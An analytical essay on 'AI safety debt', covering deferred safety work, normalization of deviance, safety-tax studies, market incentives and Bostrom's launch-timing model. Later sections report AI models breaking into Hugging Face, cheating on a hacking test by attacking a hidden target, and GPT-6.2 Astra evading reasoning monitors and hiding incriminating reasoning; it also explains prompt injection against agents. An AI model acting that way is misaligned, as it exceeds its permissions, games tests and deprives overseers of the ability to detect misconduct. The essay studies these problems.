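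Teams fix old flaws more slowly than new ones. Half of all flaws disappear within 243 days. If teams kept fixing the rest at that pace, about 35% would still be open after one year, 12% after two years and fewer than 1% after five. The actual figures are 42%, 28% and 10%. Teams fix 58% of flaws in the first year but only a third of the remainder in the second. This is probably partly because they fix the easiest and most urgent flaws first, so some of the old ones may hardly matter.

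These teams know about the flaws. Cyentia's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), a summary by the institute that analysed the data, reports that detection keeps improving while the capacity to fix flaws has barely changed. Veracode's customers are only roughly comparable to OpenAI or Anthropic, which have more money and dedicated safety teams. But many software flaws need only a routine repair. If ordinary companies put off even routine repairs, a frontier developer could easily put off safety work whose outcome is uncertain.

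### From untidy code to unsafe AI

Sculley and colleagues, drawing on their experience at Google, argued in 2015 that machine learning is especially prone to technical debt because its programs need the same upkeep as other software and also bring problems of their own. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues cite this argument in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a review of 60 studies that identifies 31 types of debt. One type is the undeclared consumer, a program that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the team that maintains the model. That team can break the program just by improving the model. The review also collects 34 guidelines for reducing debt, 26 on security and only 8 on safety, so engineers may have more tested advice on keeping attackers out than on preventing a system's own accidents.

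Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser (2018), in *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects*, applied the debt metaphor to physical danger while building software to control drones for emergency services. They defined safety debt as the safety obligations that a team leaves unfulfilled when it prioritizes a working release. Their software could fly several drones at once before it could reliably keep them from colliding. To continue field tests, the team added a temporary rule that flight routes must not overlap. The team still had to add reliable collision avoidance, but the rule removed much of the danger in the meantime. The team's process also gave one person, the Safety Master, responsibility for all safety tasks and the final say on whether a version was safe to release.

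Wallich and Douglas (2026), in *We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, extend the idea to frontier AI. They define AI safety debt as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between a system's current safety approach and the one it needs. Its principal is the cost of closing a gap today, its interest is the rise in that cost while the gap stays open, and its exposure is the harm the gap may cause in the meantime. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about what approach a system needs, and therefore about how large the debt is.

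### Why a developer waits

An invented example shows how the three parts affect a developer's decision. Suppose a developer could close a gap today for 10, and that cost grows by 10% a month, reaching 10 × 1.1¹² = 31.4 after a year. There is a 20% chance that something then forces the developer to pay it. Until then, the gap causes expected harm of 5 a month, of which the developer bears 5% and outsiders bear the rest. The example ignores anything after the year ends.

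| | Cost to the developer | Cost to everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Close the gap now | 10 | 10 |
| Wait: 20% chance of paying 31.4 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Wait: expected harm over 12 months | 3 | 60 |
| Wait: total | 9.3 | 66.3 |

The developer waits because waiting saves it 0.7, but the delay leaves everyone together 56.3 worse off. A small change would reverse this decision. The developer would close the gap immediately if it bore more than 6.2% of the harm or thought the chance of having to pay was above 22%.

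Suppose the year passes and nothing forces the developer to pay. Closing the gap now costs 31.4. Waiting another year on the same terms has an expected cost to the developer of 22.7, which combines a 20% chance of paying 98.5 with another 3 for its share of the harm. Waiting therefore saves it 8.7, which makes the decision easier than in the first year, when the two options cost nearly the same.

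The rising cost therefore has two opposite effects. A developer that expects it has a reason to act early, and if the cost grew by slightly more than 11% a month, the developer in the example would close the gap at once. But once the cost has risen, the developer has more reason to keep waiting. On these terms, it promptly fixes any gap that costs less than about 8 and puts off any that costs more, while the cost of fixing those larger gaps keeps rising.

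OpenAI lost research time while it rebuilt Astra's computing environments, which gives some idea of what catching up on deferred safety work involves. It would probably have lost less time had it done the work before so many jobs depended on the old environments, though this is a guess.

### What changes when the debt is in an AI system

Wallich and Douglas give four reasons why AI safety debt is harder to manage than ordinary technical debt. One is that a system's capabilities and uses change unpredictably, so a safeguard that was adequate in March can be inadequate in June even if nobody has changed it. Something similar happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing first designed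 MCAS as a minor system for rare situations, then gave it more authority over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable.

Closing a gap in an AI system may also require a scientific discovery. A programmer who skips a test knows roughly how long it would take to write, but nobody knows how long it will take to find a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding its intentions. The developer in the example could not estimate the principal for a gap like that, and hiring more researchers would not guarantee a repair by any particular date.

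The harm from leaving a dangerous gap open also falls mostly on third parties, so the developer may feel little of it. Untidy code, by contrast, mainly slows down the team that wrote it, which gives that team a reason to tidy it. In the example, harm to third parties accounts for the whole difference between 9.3 and 66.3.

The remaining difference is that attackers search for weaknesses in AI systems, and the systems themselves may exploit them, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face breach. A developer cannot estimate its exposure from past accidents alone if attackers and models are both becoming more capable.

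Security debt is a closer match for AI safety debt than Cunningham's untidy code is, because attackers look for old software flaws and the victims are often the software company's customers. AI safety debt also brings less familiar difficulties, since the repair may not exist yet and the system may exploit its own gaps.

### A debt card for a chatbot that gains tools

Wallich and Douglas propose keeping track of gaps in a register of debt cards. Each card links the safety claims about a system to the evidence for them and to the organisation's decisions. The card below has invented entries for a chatbot whose developer later lets it browse the web and send email.

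| | Chatbot | Same model with web and email access |
|---|---|---|
| Safety claim | It does not give users dangerous help | It does not take harmful actions, either for users or for strangers whose text it reads |
| Evidence | 5,000 test conversations | The same 5,000 conversations, none of which involved taking an action |
| Known gap | It gives a harmful answer in rare cases | It sometimes obeys instructions that it finds in web pages and emails |
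| Decision | Release it, and repeat the tests for each new version | Staff use only; a person approves every outgoing email; a named manager reviews the gap in 60 days |

The model is identical in both columns, and the old test results are still accurate, but they do not support the new claim. The exposure jumps on the day the developer switches on the new tools. Without a card, the developer might keep citing the old results as evidence that the system is safe. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Taglicht and colleagues used a set-up closer to what the second column requires. They looked for weaknesses in AI agents that ran in a live laboratory and had long-term memory, email accounts and access to files.

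Wallich and Douglas argue that a register would let an organisation add up the gaps that individual teams report and predict how its evidence will go out of date. But filling in a card would not change the cost of a repair, so the developer that saves 0.7 by waiting would still wait. Cards would help more where nobody had noticed a gap, or where nobody had the job of closing it. They would also have more effect if the person responsible for them could stop a release, as the Safety Master could in the drone project.

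### How a permissive setting hardens

Coding and browsing agents show how a default becomes hard to change. A coding agent can read files, run commands and edit programs. A browsing agent can click links, fill in forms and use accounts its user has logged in to. The company that supplies an agent, or the customer who uses it, must decide how much the agent may do without asking permission.

The main danger of a permissive setting is prompt injection. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Someone who writes a web page or an email that the model reads can therefore sometimes get it to follow their instructions instead of the user's. A chatbot that follows those instructions may give a bad answer, but an agent may act on them with all the access its user has given it.

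Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem" and describes current models as far more gullible than people. Herb Sutter, a software expert who uses AI every day, is more hopeful in *Poll*. He expects better model designs to let defenders catch up, but does not yet trust agents with his own credentials. On either view, a developer cannot buy a complete fix today, but it can reduce the exposure, chiefly by limiting what an agent may do.

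Those limits are a nuisance. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and its user spends ten seconds approving each one, the user spends about 33 minutes a day on mostly harmless requests and may soon approve everything without reading it. A permissive setting saves that time immediately, while the harm it risks is rare and may fall on someone else. A company could easily choose that setting for a first version and plan to tighten it later.

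By then, other people rely on the setting. Customers have set the agent to work overnight, when nobody is awake to approve anything, and other programs depend on the files it updates. If the company now requires approval for risky actions, the overnight work stops and customers complain. Closing the gap is harder than it was on the first day, even though the model and the setting haven't changed.

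Software companies have a similar problem with third-party code. Veracode found that this code accounts for only 9% of all security debt but 66% of critical debt. Companies take 358 days to fix half of the flaws in it, almost four months longer than for flaws in general. One reason is that a component may rely on another, and fixing the second can break the first.

Responsibility for an agent can be just as unclear. One company trains the model, another builds the agent around it, an employer buys the agent, and an employee picks the settings. The company that trained the model can say it does not control the permissions, and the employer can say it cannot retrain the model. Each may reasonably expect someone else to deal with prompt injection, so no one takes responsibility for it.

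A single company can also have gaps that no one is responsible for fixing. Barkett and colleagues use the term "structural secrecy" for how hierarchy and the division of labour keep safety information from people who could act on it. Their example is Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979. Operators there had got used to handling minor faults informally, without reporting or analysing them, and the warning signs never reached anyone with the authority and knowledge to respond. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers run a similar risk, because the staff who test a model for weaknesses may document a problem without having the power to change the release.

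### When nothing goes wrong

A long period without accidents can make a default even harder to change. In January 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger knowing that hot gas had damaged the rubber O-ring seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the launch decision, coined the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how an organisation comes to treat departures from its own safety rules as normal.

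Engineers tried repeated fixes for the O-rings, including a heat-resistant putty, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the 'Normalization of Deviance'*. The shuttle kept coming back safely, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. In Retro Report's *Lessons From the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan recalls that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

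This happened through formal reviews, in which engineers noticed damage and NASA acknowledged it, examined the evidence, accepted the risk and launched. But reviewers compared new damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard slipped without anybody deciding to lower it. If reviewers accept a risk 10% higher each time, after ten reviews the accepted risk is 2.6 times the original.

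The damage also stopped looking like a warning. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains that NASA treated the shuttle as a finished vehicle, although it was experimental and many parts had unexpected problems on every mission. Among so many problems, the O-rings did not stand out as they did after the accident, and neither did the loose foam that later destroyed another shuttle, Columbia. People who supervise an AI agent could get used to its frequent, slightly odd behavior in the same way.

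The absence of disaster is some evidence of safety, so Barkett and colleagues go too far when they call that inference logically invalid. But it is weak evidence about rare disasters. A practice with a 1% chance of disaster each time will get through 100 uses without a disaster 37% of the time, and even a practice with a 3% chance will do so about one time in twenty. A clean record also applies only to similar conditions. Challenger launched after a night of freezing temperatures, which the engineers had warned about. A company likewise moves outside the conditions of its record when it gives its agent a more capable model or lets it make payments.

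Some people in AI security think vendors of AI products are already making this mistake. Willison, a programmer and blogger, quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who observes companies treating language model output as reliable and safe even though the models do not consistently follow instructions. His remark is an expert's impression, not a survey of how companies configure their agents.

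Barkett and colleagues argue that frontier developers are prone to the same drift. They cite structural secrecy, false confidence from past success, competitive pressure and weak outside oversight. Pressure can reverse the burden of proof. NASA originally required evidence that a launch was safe, but by 1986 engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that the launch was unsafe. A developer makes a similar change if it releases each new model by default and asks its safety team for a reason to stop.

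This explanation differs from the worked example, in which the developer knows about the gap and calculates that waiting is cheaper. The managers who approved Challenger's launch believed it was safe. Making a developer bear more of the harm would change that calculation, but it might have little effect on people who no longer see a gap.

So far the evidence that this is happening at AI developers is only suggestive. Barkett and colleagues chose the three disasters they studied because investigators had documented them unusually well, but disasters alone cannot show how often similar drift ends harmlessly. They also cite the resignations of safety researchers and the repeated revision of safety frameworks, but concede that both would fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. They propose testing whether the revisions follow new safety findings, as they should if developers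 are learning, or follow competitors' moves and loosen the rules over time, as they should if deviance is becoming normal.

### Where the comparison with a loan fails

Safety debt has no lender to limit how much a developer takes on. A bank chooses to lend, checks whether the borrower can repay and charges more for a riskier loan. The people exposed to harm from deferred safety work never agreed to the risk, and nobody charges the developer more as the risk grows. A developer can therefore take on much more safety debt than a bank would allow.

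Borrowers also usually know how much they must repay and when, but a developer may never have to close a gap, or may find it impossible to close. The interest is uncertain too, so the 10% a month in the worked example is an assumption that a developer would have to check for each gap. In *Working the Program*, an interview with Cunningham, Venners quotes the programmer Kent Beck's suggestion that, with the right technology and habits, the cost of changing a program need not rise steeply over time. If few customers have built anything on an agent's permissive setting, tightening it next year may cost no more than tightening it now.

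The debt metaphor is most misleading when the harm is irreversible, because it suggests that the developer can make up for it later. A company can repay a loan late with extra interest, and a programmer can rewrite bad code, but nobody can bring back someone who has died or recall a dangerous model from everyone who has downloaded it. The damage can also exceed what the responsible company could ever pay.

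### When waiting makes sense

Carrying some safety debt can be reasonable. A developer that plans to retire a model next month may be right not to rebuild its safeguards, if the model's successor won't inherit the gap. Waiting can also make sense when a temporary limit removes most of the danger, as the ban on overlapping flight routes did. If such a limit cuts the expected harm in the worked example by 95%, from 5 to 0.25 a month, waiting costs everyone together 9.3. That is less than the 10 it costs to close the gap now, so waiting is better as long as the limit costs users less than 0.7.

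Temporary measures have their own weaknesses. In the drone project, an operator could take manual control of a drone in flight, and this had worked on many flights. Then a new operator took over with the throttle in the lowest position, and the drone fell 30 metres and broke. The team trained operators to check the switch while it looked for a better design. This kept the project going, but safety now depended on every operator remembering the training.

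A more ambitious argument for waiting is that future AI will do the safety work better and more cheaply. This is plausible for ordinary software flaws. Veracode, which sells a tool for the purpose, already recommends having AI write fixes and people check them. AI could also solve some of the scientific problems that make other gaps impossible to close today.

But AI can also add to the debt. Securosis' *The Tech Debt Crisis Is Coming*, an opinion piece from a security research firm, argues that writing code now costs almost nothing, which removes a natural limit on how much new software a company releases. Veracode's figures show that a backlog can grow even when repairs speed up. The time to fix half of all flaws fell by nine days in a year, yet security debt spread to more organisations. Veracode did not measure how much AI contributed to either trend.

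Even if AI makes repairs much cheaper, most of the cost of waiting in the worked example remains. Suppose AI cuts the price of closing the gap after a year by 90%, from 31.4 to 3.1. The total cost of waiting, across everyone, falls only from 66.3 to 60.6, because nearly all of it is harm done during the year. The developer's own cost of waiting falls from 9.3 to 3.6. Expecting cheap repairs would therefore make the developer much more willing to wait, but would do almost nothing for the people exposed in the meantime.

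## The case that safety pays for itself

Some safety work makes a product easier to sell, so developers have no commercial reason to delay it. The first large example was the training on human feedback that produced InstructGPT. People compared a language model's answers, and OpenAI trained the model to give more of the kind they preferred. The resulting model appealed even to customers who had never thought about AI safety.

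People who expect safety to keep paying for itself argue that customers want a model that follows instructions and tells the truth about its work, so a developer that neglects those qualities loses business to one that doesn't. If they are right, safety and capability will improve together, and unsafe defaults will disappear because customers won't buy models that have them.

### Why the argument is stronger for agents

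People can ignore a chatbot's answer if they dislike it, but they bear the loss when an agent spends their money badly. Suppose an agent saves a customer $3 each time it does a task, but loses them $50 each time it does something it shouldn't. If it goes wrong 8% of the time, the expected loss is $4 per task, so the customer is better off doing the task by hand. At 3% the expected loss is $1.50, so the agent is worth using. A more capable agent that still went wrong 8% of the time would not be worth using for this task unless it also saved more money.

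The 8% and 3% come from a test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI gave its models jobs in realistic email, web browsing, sales and project management software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but each job could be finished safely. OpenAI counted misaligned outcomes, such as leaked data or unauthorised purchases. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the agent should ask the user for approval.

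| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All misaligned outcomes, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| All misaligned outcomes, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The fall from 18.8% to 3.4% overstates what most customers gained, because they get the confirmation policy by default. With that policy, the rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. OpenAI also designed the jobs to provoke mistakes, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

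The comparison across the two settings supports the argument more strongly. Astra went wrong less often without the policy than Sol did with it. Removing the policy raised Sol's rate by 10.8 percentage points and Astra's by only 0.4. Asking for approval is a safety measure that takes users' time, and better training made it much less necessary. A developer that invests in such training can sell an agent that is safer and interrupts people less.

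OpenAI evidently thinks customers care about safety. In the launch announcement, it called Astra its most aligned model and told customers they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". It also reported progress against prompt injection. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handles dangerous requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones.

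### How researchers measure a safety tax

*SAVeR²* (2026) proposes a training method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If safety training lowers a model's reasoning score from J₀ to J₁, the paper defines the safety tax as J₀ − J₁. If the score does not fall, the tax is zero.

This definition adds some of the precision that Young found missing, but it is narrow. It sets the tax at zero when safety training improves the score, so it can't measure a benefit. It also leaves out computing power, delay and refusals of legitimate requests, which may matter more to a developer than a point on a math test.

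Early measurements mostly found a loss of capability. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. Their most effective remedy was model merging, which combines the learned parameters of different versions of a model. These losses are compatible with InstructGPT's popularity, because most customers can still prefer a model that has lost some skill at translation.

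In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that anyone can download, on 1,000 safety examples, using two different sets. The DirectRefusal set paired each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while the SafeChain examples contained long reasoning. They then measured the model's accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and had another AI model judge how many of its answers to 1,000 harmful questions were harmful.

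| | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training, which is capability work, more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. This counts against the claim that safety and capability rise together. SafeChain then halved the harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 7 points. DirectRefusal removed nearly all of them but lowered accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training.

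Sometimes the tax bought nothing. On another model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered the score on a science test from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. One of the paper's sample questions asks for "the f word" in Spanish. Before safety training, s1.1-32B worked out an answer. After SafeChain it still tried to answer, but got it wrong. (The paper treats the question as harmful, though a translator might have good reason to ask it.)

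These results come from a method that used little compute and did badly, so they don't show what a frontier developer has to give up. DirectRefusal training took about ten minutes on eight chips, and the researchers added it only after the model had learned to reason. OpenAI describes alignment work on Astra at every stage, from choosing the first training data to grading answers in reinforcement learning. Part of the tax that Huang and colleagues measured may therefore come from leaving safety until last.

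Training on SafeChain lowered the science test score of a model called DeepSeek32B by only one point. A related model had generated the SafeChain examples, so Huang and colleagues suspected that safety data reduce a model's performance less when they resemble what it would write anyway. But harmful answers also fell less, from 50.7% to 42.1%.

Later researchers have tried to keep models safe with less loss of reasoning ability, using methods such as SafeSteer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. *SAVeR²* first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

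The 2025 survey still describes some loss of general performance as inevitable, and reports a slight loss even with the better remedies. "Inevitable" seems too strong, because most of the evidence comes from small models and brief additional training. But nobody has shown that the loss is zero for every kind of safety, and in the race models a small handicap can be enough to change a developer's choice.

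### A filter, and who pays for it

A safety measure can leave a model's reasoning intact and still block legitimate use. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its developer adds a filter. The filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the legitimate ones. It stops 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones.

Fewer than 2% of the requests the filter blocks are harmful, so almost everyone it refuses has done nothing wrong. These users notice the inconvenience, but the people the filter protects never learn that it helped them.

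An example with invented figures shows who gains and who loses. Suppose each wrongful refusal costs the user $1 in wasted time and the developer 20 cents in lost business, while each harmful request that gets through causes $200 of harm on average. The developer bears 2% of that harm through lawsuits and bad publicity, and outsiders bear the rest.

| | Gain from 95 harmful requests stopped | Loss from 5,000 legitimate requests refused | Net |
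|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $380 | $1,000 | −$620 |
| Legitimate users | $0 | $5,000 | −$5,000 |
| Outsiders | $18,620 | $0 | +$18,620 |
| Everyone together | $19,000 | $6,000 | +$13,000 |

The filter is well worth having, but the developer loses $620 by installing it and its customers lose more. If a rival offers the same chatbot without the filter, legitimate users have a reason to switch.

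Better engineering can change this. If the filter wrongly blocked only 0.1% of legitimate requests, the developer would lose $200 and gain $380, so it would install the filter for its own benefit. The break-even point is about 0.19%. The optimistic view is worth taking seriously because developers can make a filter more precise without any change in the law or in how much they care about strangers.

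At the same prices, cutting wrongful refusals from 0.5% to 0.4% is worth $1,200 to everyone combined, and catching the last five harmful requests is worth $1,000. But the developer gains only $200 from cutting refusals and $20 from catching the harmful requests, so a developer guided by profit would put far more effort into cutting refusals.

A stricter filter can leave outsiders and users worse off overall. If the developer tightened the filter to catch 99% of harmful requests, but it then blocked 2% of legitimate ones, it would stop four more harmful requests and refuse 15,000 more legitimate ones. At these prices, the change would prevent $800 of harm and cost $18,000.

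### When the customer is another business

Many people use frontier models through another company's product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this arrangement with a provider that trains a language model and several competing firms that build on it. In one of the paper's examples, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

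The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies add their own safety training and then compete for customers. When a chatbot makes a mistake, the agency loses reputation or faces a penalty. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

An agency's cost per sale is a + b/N^β, where N is the amount of useful safety training its chatbot has had, a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b sets the size of the extra cost from having too little, and β sets how fast that extra cost falls as training increases. An agency that makes its chatbot safer has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry gains nothing when they switch. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

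Under Tsoy's formulas, a cut in costs is worth (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much to the agency that makes it as to the whole industry, where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five agencies and γ = 0.5, the factor is about 2.33. If β is 1, the amount of safety training rises with the square root of that factor, so each chatbot gets about 53% more than the industry would choose. With two agencies, the excess is about 15%.

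Competition raises safety here because a careless agency bears the losses from its own accidents. But as more agencies enter the market, each one earns less and has less reason to invest in safety training, so the total can fall. The total rises again once there are enough agencies to make the provider's own safety training worthwhile.

The provider has the opposite problem. Its safety training helps every agency at once, but it recovers only part of the value through fees. Suppose it charges a flat subscription, captures half the gain from each deal, and does general training whose value to the agencies grows with the square root of the amount. As long as the agencies do some safety training of their own, the provider does a quarter of the safety training that would maximise joint profit. The agencies would gain by paying it to do more, but each negotiates separately and none has a reason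 to pay for training that benefits the others.

OpenAI and Anthropic are in the provider's position whenever other companies build on their models, so this half of the result is the less comforting one for frontier AI. The agencies' "too much" is relative to the industry's profits and may still be too little for the public. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers, and the model excludes catastrophic risks. The model also has only one provider, so it doesn't include a race between frontier developers.

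The model also assumes that extra safety training never makes a language model less useful. This assumption fits cases like InstructGPT much better than it fits DirectRefusal.

### Capability under the name of safety

A better safety score may only mean that a model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models on safety benchmarks and on tests of general ability. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks closely tracked both general ability and the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no additional safety work, and present the higher score as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

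If a more capable model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, customers are safer, and they may not care where the improvement came from. Benchmarks of this type support the idea that safety and capability rise together, but they are poor evidence that a developer is investing in safety. They also don't measure dangers that grow with capability. For example, the model that OpenAI called its most aligned was also the first to reach the Critical threshold for hacking ability.

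OpenAI's workplace test is open to the same doubt, since a more capable agent should be better at interpreting an ambiguous instruction. But GPT-5.6 Sol produced more misaligned outcomes on the workplace test than its sibling GPT-5.6 Terra (18.8% against 13.5%), even though it scored higher on a test of usefulness to doctors (60.5 against 57.7). Greater ability did not make Sol safer than Terra, so OpenAI's safety training probably accounts for much of Astra's improvement. This is only one pair of models, however, and OpenAI warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

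### Why a leading model still guesses

Customers should care a great deal about whether a model admits that it doesn't know something, yet leading models differ widely on this. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall in November 2026. On the firm's test of factual knowledge, the same model guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4%.

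Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. Two models that each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly would score the same on a test that reports only accuracy. But if the first has a hallucination rate of 59%, it gives about 24 wrong answers and leaves about 16 questions without a full answer, while the second, with a rate of 4%, gives about two wrong answers.

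A low guessing rate doesn't by itself make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. But Gemini 4 Carbon combined a low rate with high ability. It guessed on 11%, had the best net score on the knowledge test at the time, and was only two points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the overall ranking. The difference in guessing therefore looks more like a result of how developers train their models than an unavoidable consequence of capability.

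The way tests award points helps explain why models are overconfident. If a model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly and wrong answers aren't penalized, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and admitting ignorance earns none. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests without such a penalty give developers a reason to train models to attempt every question. Developers who compete for rankings on these tests then produce overconfident models, even if their customers would prefer honest ones.

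Once someone measures guessing, developers can reduce it quickly. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the new test despite guessing at a rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Within a year, Google had models with rates of 4% and 11%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, without any loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis has since removed the easiest questions, so the 59% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's models have worsened.

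Buyers who rely on developers' own figures have a harder time comparing models. Fortune (2026) reported that on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its announcement first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% and later as 2%. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol also changed, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate of performance. Artificial Analysis put the rate for the same model at 51%, on a different test. A company choosing a supplier could easily compare one developer's 2% with another's 11% and draw the wrong conclusion.

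### Which kinds of safety the market rewards

Customers can put pressure on a developer, as they did with OpenAI over GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes mostly negative feedback about a model that solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wants. Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with", and promised to prioritize this in the next releases.

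Customers had much less reason to notice some of the other changes. OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning, at least in some settings. Mowshowitz comments in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI does not seem to have a plan to fix this. The previous release, GPT-6 Astra, had followed the same pattern. It made fewer unauthorised purchases and resisted prompt injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was also less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning, which makes misconduct harder to detect.

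The division has exceptions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it began monitoring all outside use in which the model operates tools. OpenAI said this took a significant amount of computing power, though few customers would have noticed if the company hadn't done it.

OpenAI also advertised a result that mainly concerns outsiders. After its models broke into Hugging Face, it built a test in which a model could cheat on a very difficult hacking task by attacking an easier target hidden in the surrounding software. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target 55.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A business might reasonably worry that an agent willing to attack a stranger's computers would also misuse the business's own, so good behaviour towards outsiders can become a selling point once people have heard of a failure.

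The market is therefore most likely to reward safety that protects the buyer from a loss the buyer can trace to the model, such as an unwanted purchase or a leaked file. The market can also protect the buyer's own customers, as it does in Tsoy's model, but only as far as their injuries damage the buyer's reputation or lead to penalties. It seems to need an independent test that penalises guessing before it will reward honesty about facts. It gives a developer little reason to catch the last five harmful requests, or to keep a model's reasoning easy to monitor, because those measures mostly protect people who aren't paying for the model.

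## The case that moving fast is the better choice

Some people accept that safety measures slow developers down and that customers reward only some of those measures, but still think developers should move fast. One of their reasons is that delay also harms people who had no say in it, such as patients who die before a cure arrives.

### Delay costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

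His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies. With a probability p of catastrophe, launching now gives each person an average of (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as p is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, that threshold would fall to 33%.

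Developers can also delay the launch while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's next model, a person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during each year of delay, while safety research removes a fixed share of the system's remaining risk each year. The best length of delay depends on the size of that share and on how risky the system is today.

| Share of the risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today |
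|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

In the middle row, another year of research is worth the wait only while the risk that the system kills everyone is above about 19%. Below that, the expected deaths during the wait outweigh the gain in safety, so the best policy in this model can be to launch with a risk of nearly one in five.

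Bostrom also considers a case where safety research speeds up once there is a finished system to study. In one scenario, researchers remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is about 1.3 years, by which time the risk has roughly halved. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

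The obvious objection is that this counts only people alive today. Bostrom acknowledges the limit and leaves future generations for later work. In his basic model, the best delay was 8 months for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. Adding future generations raises it to about 7 years if they together matter as much as everyone alive today and lose nothing by waiting, and to about 28 years if they matter ten times as much.

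The result also depends on how much people value their own distant future. With a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately. But if people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years.

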